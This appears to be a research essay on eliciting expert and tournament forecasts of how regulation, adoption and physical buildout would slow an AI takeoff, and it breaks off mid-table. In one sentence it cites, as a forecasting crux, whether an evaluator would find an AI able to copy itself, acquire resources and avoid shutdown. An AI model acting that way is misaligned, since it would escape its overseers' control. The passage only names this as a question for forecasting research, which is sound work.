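In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' cost forecasts with the costs of six energy technologies in 2019. They also made forecasts with simple models that used only data from before each forecast date. Some models followed Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 28%, a battery that costs $100 will cost $72 after one doubling and $52 after two. Others followed Moore's law, under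 which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

The models' 5–95% ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods still overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither method captured.

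*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, also warns against generalising, because the forecasts looked no more than ten years ahead and covered a few related technologies in one unusual period. The six results are less independent than they look, since one wave of subsidies and Chinese manufacturing could have lowered several costs at once.

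Wind power shows that a simple model can fail as badly as a panel of experts. Specialists in a 2015 elicitation expected onshore costs to fall slowly, but by 2019 costs were below even the median expert's estimate for a low-cost scenario with a 10% chance. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, estimates that onshore costs in those five years fell by 35–46% with each doubling of capacity, two to four times the long-term rate, so a model fitted to the earlier trend would also have missed the change.

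Less formal forecasts erred in the same direction. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks. According to the paper, these forecasts pointed to battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price the market reached in 2024.

The energy record gives stronger grounds for widening experts' ranges for AI frictions than for shifting them in either direction. It doesn't establish that experts will overestimate these frictions, because a technology can become cheap and still spread slowly. Quartz reported that politics and opposition from established energy companies had kept renewable energy from spreading as fast as its costs fell. But *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* points out that most energy-economy models have underestimated how fast renewables would be deployed.

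It also suggests adding a simple model to the panel as if it were another expert. For robot production, the analyst could extrapolate the past growth rate, base the forecast's range on the past errors of similar extrapolations, and score the model on the same calibration questions. If the model beats most of the panel, the final distribution should include its forecast. This requires a long enough data series, which many regulatory delays lack. The forecast also depends on which model the analyst chooses. *The structure of technological learning* found that several defensible models of hydrogen equipment costs gave materially different projections even with the same assumed learning rate.

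### Whether skill carries over to an economy with highly capable AI

The main objection to calibration questions is that an expert who judges today's delays well may misjudge later ones, once AI is much more capable. This objection depends on three claims, some better supported than others: that AI will change what causes delays, that an expert's skill is tied to the present causes, and that testing that skill is therefore useless.

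AI will probably change some causes of delay much more than others. It can already draft documents quickly, and an environmental review consists largely of documents. But Bagley concludes that most of the cost of federal permitting comes from the precautions that agencies and developers take against losing in court. Faster drafting would not remove that risk, and AI could also help opponents write lawsuits. In software, the steps around coding held back releases even as coding activity nearly tripled. An expert's knowledge of which step limits a process today therefore stays relevant until AI takes over that step or lets people avoid it, and experts may not foresee when that will happen.

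The claim that skill is tied to present causes is harder to test. Cooke and colleagues' shuffling experiment showed that some panellists are persistently worse than others at stating uncertainty, but each panel's questions came from a single field under fairly stable conditions. The energy forecasts are more informative because conditions changed after the experts had answered. Their ranges were often too narrow, which supports the objection. In the wind survey, however, the more accurate experts had given wider and more optimistic ranges. Willingness to admit uncertainty may therefore remain more useful than knowledge of typical delays when conditions change. One survey of one industry is weak evidence for this, especially since costs changed so much that almost any optimistic answer would have looked good.

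A low score on the test questions is a good reason to distrust an expert's range at every level of AI ability, even if the skill they test carries over poorly. A high score is a much weaker reason to trust the range, because the expert may only have learned how the present system works.

Weighting experts by their scores is therefore easiest to justify for forecasts about AI slightly better than today's. For AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, excluding the worst scorers and weighting everyone else equally is safer. Publishing both versions would show how much the results depend on the assumption that skill on the test questions carries over to the forecasts.

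### Questions about the near future, emergencies and physical limits

The analyst can reduce the problem by asking questions that settle while AI is spreading. A panel that met in January 2027 could answer these:

| Friction | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | How many EU harmonised standards for high-risk AI will appear between 1 February and 31 July 2027? | The EU's Official Journal |
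| Regulation | For drugs that the FDA approves under its priority vouchers in that period, what will be the median number of days between the award of the voucher and the approval? | The FDA's dated announcements |
| Adoption | What percentage of US firms will report using AI in the last Census Bureau survey conducted before 31 July 2027? | The published survey |
| Buildout | Of 20 named US data centres due to open in that period, how many will be running by 31 July? | Three energy analysts named in advance |

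Nobody can look up the answers, and the analyst could still score the forecasts within the year. But over only six months, an expert could do well by assuming that recent trends will continue. The questions become more valuable if the same people answer a new set every six months. If their ranges capture fewer and fewer of the outcomes as AI improves, that would be direct evidence that their skill is not carrying over. The modeller could then use the data to decide how much to widen the later distributions.

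Past emergencies test whether experts can imagine a large break from normal speed. Epoch AI compared how fast production grew before and after sudden increases in demand:

| Product | Yearly growth factor before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
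| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Epoch AI treats ratios of 1.4 to 2.2 as the most comparable to a rush for robots. Quadruped production now doubles every 10 months, or grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. Multiplying that factor by 1.4 gives 3.2, or a doubling every 7 months, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.1, or a doubling every 5 months. The full set of ratios runs from 1.2 to 4.7, so a narrow range from an expert for a new case would be hard to defend.

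As in the target question about data centres, the buyers in these cases wanted everything that factories could make. But to speed up production, wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, whereas an AI boom would bring private money and machine labour. Epoch AI does not know whether the cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots.

Regulators can also speed up sharply. Under a voucher programme that began in June 2025, the FDA promises decisions on selected drugs within one to two months of a complete application. American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA’s Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program* puts the usual period at 10 to 12 months and reports concerns about the programme's transparency and legal basis. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reports that one cancer treatment received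 its voucher in December 2025 and won approval about three months later. The FDA's page, *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, lists approvals with their dates, so an analyst can turn individual cases into calibration questions. These cases show how fast a willing regulator can move on a few favoured products, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle thousands of applications or a technology it feared.

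Some parts of a delay depend on materials and machines, and experts can judge those without predicting how AI will change society. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method from energy research that uses this kind of judgement. Experts have a poor record of forecasting costs directly, but they can reliably rate how complex a component's design is and how much it must be customised for each site. Researchers then use data on older technologies to convert those ratings into rates of cost reduction. When a 2024 study applied the method to solar and wind power, its projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs. Overlap is a lenient test, since any range will overlap if it is wide enough, but it makes sense to estimate delays in the same way, with experts rating the technology and researchers converting the ratings using past data.

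For humanoid robots, an engineer could estimate how many gearboxes each robot needs and how many the world can make. In Epoch AI's design, a humanoid needs six planetary gearboxes, so

3 million gearboxes a year / 6 per robot = 500,000 robots a year

That is about 30 times the output of 2025, if every gearbox goes to humanoids. Building new factories typically adds a delay of 10 to 12 months in China, or 6 to 9 at best, and more than two years in most Western countries. Converting a car plant in the United States can take 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI considers 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible, if demand increases hugely at the end of 2027. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck, particularly with gearboxes.

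Those projections assume that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion, with no help from superintelligent AI and few robots building other robots. The ceiling calculated from the gearbox supply does not depend on that assumption, but it does depend on the robot's design. Some manufacturers want far more dexterous hands, which could triple the number of gearboxes per robot and lower the ceiling to about 167,000 robots a year, while a simpler robot would raise it. The analyst should specify the design in the question and ask separately how likely AI is to find a design that needs fewer of the scarce parts.

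## Forecasting tournaments and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

An expert panel is usually small and answers once or twice. A forecasting tournament has dozens or thousands of participants, who revise their probabilities as news arrives and compete for prizes for accuracy. Researchers need separate calibration questions to judge how far to trust a panel's members, whereas nearly every question in a tournament tests the participants' accuracy.

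IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the best-known forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Most questions settled within a year, and the organisers chose those for which a reasonable probability estimate lay between 10% and 90%. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It put its most accurate forecasters, who became known as superforecasters, into teams together. They had no special training in most of the subjects they forecast.

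### Scoring a probability

The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to each possible answer. For a yes-or-no question, 0 is the best score and 2 is the worst. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance that a particular data centre will open by July would score 0.18 if it does and 0.98 if it doesn't.

score if it opens = (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18

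score if it does not = (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98

A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.5 whether or not the event happens. If the forecaster believes 70% and says so, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. Exaggerating to 90% would raise the expected score to 0.50, which is worse, so the forecaster does better by reporting 70%.

The score is of little use for very unlikely events. If a permanent ban on data centres does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0002 and a forecast of 0.01% scores even closer to zero, although the first forecast is a hundred times the second. Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, made the same point about one-in-a-billion events in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Probably none of them will happen, so nobody will learn whose forecasts were right.

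### Paying for answers that come too late

A small prize for being right about 2100 gives forecasters little reason to think hard today. Reciprocal scoring is one way to address this, because it rewards forecasters for predicting another group's answers, and organisers can pay them as soon as they have those answers. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that this might work because the most accurate answer is the natural one for every team to choose if each expects the others to aim for accuracy. The method also works for conditional questions, so it could reward forecasts of a delay that assume AI stays at a stated level, even though nobody will ever be able to check those forecasts against events.

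Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions whose answers became known. They divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One had no financial incentive to be accurate, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two groups with financial incentives were about equally accurate, and both did better than the group without one.

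The method depends heavily on whose answers people have to predict. Karger's example is a random person in New York, whose most likely answer to a hard question might be 50%. Even a well-informed target group creates a problem, because people are penalized for using knowledge that the group lacks. Suppose an engineer has heard from a supplier that transformers are running late, and puts the chance of a long grid delay at 60%. If the engineer expects superforecasters to say 30%, the best-scoring answer is 30%, and the study loses what the engineer knows about the delay. The experiment probably couldn't have revealed this problem, since few members of the public know something relevant that superforecasters do not.

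### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used both kinds of reward in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, according to a post on the tournament's biological questions by the institute and Bridget Williams. The institute's post on AI timelines swaps the two numbers, but 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey, so the figures given here are almost certainly right. The experts worked on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general.

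Everyone had to estimate the chance of global catastrophe and human extinction from several causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more. The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone, without seeing anybody else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
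3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which discussed the questions again.
4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams, and its members made their final revisions.

Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words. Each team kept a shared page with the best arguments for its median forecast, for a higher one and for a lower one.

The institute set aside money for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It also paid cash prizes for persuasion, to the people whose explanations their teammates found most useful. For the long-run risks, it asked for each person's own belief without a reward, then paid for good predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say. Its report relies mainly on the unrewarded beliefs, which avoids the engineer's problem.

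Neither group is representative of its profession. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, and three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they didn't consider the risks serious. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), a reader quotes the full report's finding that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

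### Four months of argument and little agreement

The median expert finished with a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 1%. They disagreed most about AI. AI experts' estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction fell from 6% to 3%, and superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed, but the experts' final figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger is reluctant to credit the debate for the narrowing, since public attention to AI safety was also growing at the time.

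Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no outcome was likely to embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. These participants also overestimated how worried others were. If this explanation is right, debate will help least with delays that will only be observed after a takeoff.

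The tournament's format may also be partly to blame. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement described waiting more than a week for replies, reading hastily written notes and working in teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One spent around 90 minutes on a single first forecast. Another reader put the dropout rates at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Karger thinks the dropouts had little effect on the final numbers, but would now ask fewer questions and structure the debates more. For a later study of nuclear risk, the institute switched to surveys to avoid losing so many experts, and its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also uses surveys.

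### The question about 15% growth

One question was close to being about an AI takeoff. Participants estimated the chance that, in at least one year up to 2100, the world's real output would be more than 15% above its previous yearly peak. Growth that only makes up for an earlier fall doesn't count, so if output fell from 100 to 80 and then rose to 95, the 19% growth in the recovery year would not qualify.

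Superforecasters gave a median of 2.75%, and AI experts gave 25%. The two groups disagreed much less about what AI would be able to do. Experts expected a system that met a list of demanding tests by 2046, and superforecasters by 2060. The groups also estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and answered 87% and 75%. If growth above 15% is possible only with such AI, these medians imply the following:

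AI experts: 25% / 87% = a 29% chance of such growth, given that the AI exists

superforecasters: 2.75% / 75% = a 4% chance

Karger thinks superforecasters expected the world to adopt AI gradually and under regulation. If so, much of the disagreement about growth was about frictions, which nobody had asked about directly.

This reading is plausible, but the 25% comes from only five people. After the tournament, the institute asked many more participants the same question in a survey without rewards or discussion. A post by the institute and Rose Hadshar gives both sets of answers. The first column of results covers only people who also took the later survey, and the numbers in brackets show how many people answered.

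| Group | Tournament: growth above 15% by 2100 | Later survey: same question | Later survey: "transformative AI" by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34) | 3% (78) | 3.8% (78) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) | 16% (58) |
| AI experts | 25% (5) | 5% (23) | 15% (23) |

With 23 AI experts instead of five, the median fell to 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%. The last column raises further doubt, because every group's median was higher for transformative AI by 2070 than for growth above 15% by 2100. The survey defined transformative AI as growth above the same 15% threshold, so it can't be more likely by the earlier date. The words "transformative AI" may have led people to think about the technology instead of the economy. None of these figures therefore reliably measures how much friction experts expect, and they suggest that a friction study needs to ask about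 the delay itself.

### How accurate the forecasts were by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could explain. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

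Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI actually reached on MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and to AI achieving a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
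| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. This is evidence that the experts forecast AI capabilities better, but it is weaker than four independent successes would be, because the outcomes resulted mostly from the same rapid improvement in language models.

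Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts had expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were closer for AI and further off for climate technology.

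For physical buildout, this suggests that a panel could underestimate delays, and that people who work in an industry may do so more than outsiders. But the evidence covers only two technologies, and both depended heavily on subsidies and on customers willing to pay extra. Weak demand could explain much of the shortfall, whereas a takeoff model's buildout question assumes that buyers order everything builders can deliver. The solar and battery forecasts in the energy record, by contrast, underestimated progress, and AI spending seems to fit that pattern better. Superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million and experts expected $65 million, but by September 2024 Karger thought both figures would prove too low. Because forecasts have erred in both directions, an analyst should widen the ranges for buildout before shifting them.

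Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

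The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about any of the long-run risks, so the scores give no reason to prefer the high estimates or the low ones. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030.

### Looking for early questions that matter

A short-run question helps with a long-run estimate only if its answer would change that estimate. In a post on the tournament's lessons, the institute and Avital Morris admit that many of the early questions didn't meet this condition. People who disagreed strongly about the risk of extinction by 2100 often made the same forecasts for the next few years, so the outcomes couldn't show who was right.

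In the conditional-trees study, McCaslin and colleagues looked for better questions. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then which events, at least 10% likely, would greatly change that number. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of extinction if the event did or did not happen.

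These three numbers determine a question's value of information. The institute's later work gives an example of a strong question. A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% sees a 20% chance of some early event, and would move to 6.2% if it happened and to 29.7% if it did not. The two possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the starting one:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

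An analyst can use this sum to catch inconsistent answers. An event that would change someone's mind completely has little value if that person thinks it is almost impossible.

The new questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting websites, though that is a low bar. McCaslin and colleagues measure informativeness as a percentage of what a forecaster would learn from knowing the final answer. The best new question scored 6.3%, and the best website question scored 0.3%. A new question about revenue from deep learning, the closest of the top five to the topic of adoption, scored 1.7%. The ratings come from eight people, and the process took so much labour that McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

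For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, in April and May 2023. In this adversarial collaboration, the two sides worked together to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. The median worried participant spent 31 hours on the project and the median sceptic spent 80. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

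Their estimates of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 still hardly converged. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer should narrow a 22.7-percentage-point gap by only 1.2 points.

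Near-term economic effects did not look like strong cruxes either. That result may not apply to frictions, because the speed at which call centres adopt AI is weak evidence about extinction by 2100 but much closer to the delay that a takeoff model needs. Both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 at around 90%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics' reasons had much to do with friction. They argued that the world usually changes slowly, that physical abilities matter, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

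### A tournament for frictions

A friction tournament that opened in January 2027 could use these five questions, all of which settle by the end of 2028:

| Friction | Early question | What settles it | Long-run question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Will the FDA authorise an AI system to read adult chest X-rays without a radiologist's review by 30 November 2028? | The FDA's published decisions | Will that approval come more than five years after the first announced application? |
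| Regulation | Will a national law in force on that date make any AI developer wait at least 30 days before using a new model in its own research? | The text of the law | Will any such wait exceed six months when AI can first do all AI research? |
| Adoption | Will average US employment of customer service representatives be at least 15% lower in 2027 than in 2026? | The Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual averages | Will AI take more than five years to do half of US customer support, once it is able to? |
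| Buildout | Will US data-centre capacity in operation grow by at least 30% from mid-2027 to mid-2028? | The median estimate of three energy analysts named in advance | With unlimited orders, will capacity grow by more than 50% in the third year after AI can do almost any remote job? |
| Buildout | Will world production of robotic arms be at least 30% higher in 2027 than in 2025? | The median estimate of three robotics analysts named in advance | With unlimited orders, will production take more than five years to grow tenfold after that point? |

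The thresholds should be ones that forecasters could disagree about. Robotic-arm production has been doubling every 98 months, which implies growth of about 18% in two years, so a threshold of 30% tests whether production is growing faster than its trend.

At the start, each participant gives a probability for the early question and one for the long-run question, then says what the long-run probability would be if the answer to the early question were yes, and if it were no. For example, using invented numbers, an equipment maker might give a 60% chance that data-centre capacity could grow by more than 50%, while a grid engineer might give a 15% chance.

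| | Chance of a yes to the early question | Long-run estimate now | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment maker | 70% | 60% | 66% | 46% |
| Grid engineer | 30% | 15% | 29% | 9% |
| Gap | | 45 points | 37 points | 37 points |

The gap shrinks by 8 points whether the answer is yes or no, because the more surprised forecaster changes their estimate more. If both had given a 50% chance of a yes, and each one's estimate would still be 20 points different after a yes than after a no, their estimates would move together and the gap would stay at 45. The organisers should test candidate questions on a few people from each side and drop those on which the sides agree.

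The early answers also don't separate frictions from progress in AI. The FDA may authorise nothing because it is slow, the software is not good enough or no company applies. Employers may cut customer service jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. Participants should give a separate "after a no" estimate for each likely cause, and the organisers then record what happened.

Respondents may give very small probabilities when asked about a legal wait, and such answers are sensitive to any examples the organisers supply. In a follow-up to its survey of the public about extinction, the Forecasting Research Institute removed the rarest events from the list of examples, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. The organisers should therefore check whether changing the examples changes the answers.

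In a sensible format, experts would first forecast privately, then join one video call in mixed teams of three to five, and then submit a short update every three months. This would be much less work for them than the 2022 tournament was. Prizes could reward low Brier scores, useful explanations and new questions that prove informative. The organisers should also enter a simple trend forecast in the tournament.

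Five questions are too few to show who is skilled. Suppose the questions are independent and each has a true 70% chance of a yes. A forecaster who always says 70% will beat one who always says 50% in only 53% of cases, tie in 31% and lose in 16%. The scores can motivate people, but the analyst should not use them to weight forecasts. Once the questions have settled, everyone gives a new long-run estimate. If the grid engineer said a yes would raise their estimate from 15% to 29%, but it stayed at 15% after a yes, the organisers should ask why before putting either number into a model.

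## What experts have estimated so far

The economic survey by Karger and colleagues and the monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel come closest to measuring how much experts think frictions will slow AI's effects. Both contain useful numbers, but most of these depend on other factors besides the length of delays, such as how soon AI will be able to do the work and how much it would add to output.

### Growth forecasts at three levels of AI ability

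Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Each person forecast US growth overall and under three scenarios for what AI can do at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

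The scenarios describe what AI can do but not how widely it is adopted, so respondents could only account for any friction they expected in their growth forecasts. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth. "AI experts" combines the company staff and policy researchers.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
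| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The forecasts for 2025–2029 are limited evidence about frictions. They cover growth up to the start of 2030, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of that year, so most of the growth comes before AI has reached the stated level. The later forecasts start about fourteen years after that point. Even then, the median economist expected an economy with AI that outperforms people at most tasks to grow by 3.5% a year, slower than the 4.06% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. Economists were far from sure, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7%, compared with 2.3% to 9.3% for AI experts.

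Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also named shortages of energy, chips and data centres, and the responses of regulators and other institutions. Some of their other reasons, such as an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars, would hold growth down even without AI.

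A few respondents came close to estimating the length of a delay. One economist wrote that the median manufacturer had taken 50 years to switch to electricity, and another that earlier general-purpose technologies had taken two to four decades to show their full effect. Both expected AI to spread faster, but neither gave the estimate of how much faster that is needed to model a takeoff.

The survey also asked about policies, two of which resemble a change in a friction. One would spend 0.4% of US output a year (about $120 billion) on AI and speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants. The median economist expected it to raise annual growth by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. The other would tax the heaviest AI users $50 per megawatt-hour, more than a third of the average US electricity price, and the median economist expected no effect on growth. It is hard to estimate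 a friction from either answer. The first policy combines faster permits with more spending, so the answer doesn't isolate the effect of permits. An economist could expect the tax to change nothing because builders would pay it and keep building, or because AI adds little to growth anyway.

The sample is another reason for caution. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 finished the survey. Checks on who qualified left 121, of whom 69 were economists. These economists were younger, more often European and less often cited than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Reweighting by experience and region barely changed the main results, but it cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as how much people who volunteer for an eight-hour survey care about AI.

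The survey page also displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied on it too heavily. That would make it hard to infer frictions from the forecasts, because an economist who simply stays close to the past growth shown on the page gives the same forecast as one who has thought hard about frictions and expects them to be severe.

### Whether experts disagree about AI or about its effects

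The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people forecast different growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this on their own data. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's quantiles, pooled the distributions, and split the total variance (a measure of spread based on squared distances from the average) into four parts. These are the shares for economists' forecasts of growth:

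| Source of the variance | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which level AI will reach | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which level AI will reach | 0.3% | 0.3% |

For the earlier period, disagreement about AI's effects therefore counted for about fifty times as much as disagreement about its abilities. Economists' answers show roughly where this ratio comes from. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. On average they expected growth under rapid progress to be about one percentage point higher than otherwise. Two economists at those quartiles who agree about everything else would therefore have overall forecasts that differ by only

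(0.20 − 0.067) × 1 = 0.13 percentage points

But the quartiles for growth in the moderate scenario were 2.2% and 3.0%, a difference of 0.8 percentage points. Because variance depends on squared differences, the second gap contributes 36 times as much to it as the first.

The result does not settle the argument with Cunningham. Disagreement about AI's abilities matters little here because these economists expect rapid progress to add so little growth. By the same arithmetic, the same two economists would differ by 1.3 points if they expected rapid progress to add ten points. A modeller who thinks advanced AI could have very large effects therefore cannot conclude from the 0.3% that the timing of AI progress hardly matters.

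The method also treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, so if one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, their disagreement about AI progress is counted as disagreement about its effects. The error is probably small. Median growth differed by only 0.6 points between the two scenarios, so correcting it would move perhaps one or two of the 16.1 percentage points. Karger and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in that each scenario bundles cognitive abilities with robotics. Respondents who departed from the descriptions usually imagined faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robots, which would matter a good deal for physical frictions.

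The 16.1% is not all about frictions either. It includes different views on how much AI could add to output if everyone used it fully, how many new jobs would appear, and how fast the economy would grow without AI. The largest share, 78.7%, is more directly useful for designing a friction study. It came from individuals' own uncertainty, which a study that collected only best guesses would have missed. The balance depends on the subject, however. Across all questions in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each made up about half of the variation.

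### Why a growth forecast does not reveal the length of a delay

Many different delays give the same growth rate, so a modeller cannot infer the delays by lengthening them in a takeoff model until its growth matches the economists' 3.5%.

Suppose the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, and that AI adds 1.5% a year while it spreads. How long it takes to spread then depends on how much it will eventually add to output:

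years to spread = ln(1 + total gain) / ln(1.015)

| Total gain in output from AI | Years to spread |
|---|---|
| 35% | 20 |
| 100% | 47 |
| 500% | 120 |

Three economists who each believe in a different one of these futures would all forecast growth of about 3.5% for 2045–2049, provided that the spread is still under way, even though the longest delay is six times the shortest. The 500% gain in the last row is not absurd, since it means a sixfold rise in output, which was Davidson's guess for unlimited human-level AI without additional machines or buildings.

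A low growth forecast can even come from expecting a *short* delay. If AI spread through the economy in the 2030s and early 2040s, growth might be back near 2% by 2045. Some respondents reasoned this way. One economist expected most of the effect on output to have occurred by 2050, and a superforecaster noted that growth in 2045–2050 would be much lower if the main phase of adoption had just ended. In the table of medians, their forecasts look the same as those of people who expect AI to spread very slowly.

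Long-range odds on very fast growth have a similar limitation, because they don't distinguish short delays from long ones. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2024), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, considers what would happen if developers built AI that could broadly substitute for human labour. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of growth far above recent rates by 2100 at roughly 50%, and acknowledged that regulation, physical limits and problems of alignment (making AI do what people intend) left wide uncertainty. If such AI arrived in 2035, that estimate would cover explosive growth that began five years later, in 2040, or sixty years later, in 2095.

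It is still well above the 4% for superforecasters and 29% for AI experts implied by the 2022 tournament's medians, though those figures are based on a different threshold and condition.

### What the monthly panel expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has asked about regulation, adoption and buildout separately, which gets closer to individual frictions than a growth forecast can.

| Friction | Experts' forecast | What a takeoff model needs |
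|---|---|---|
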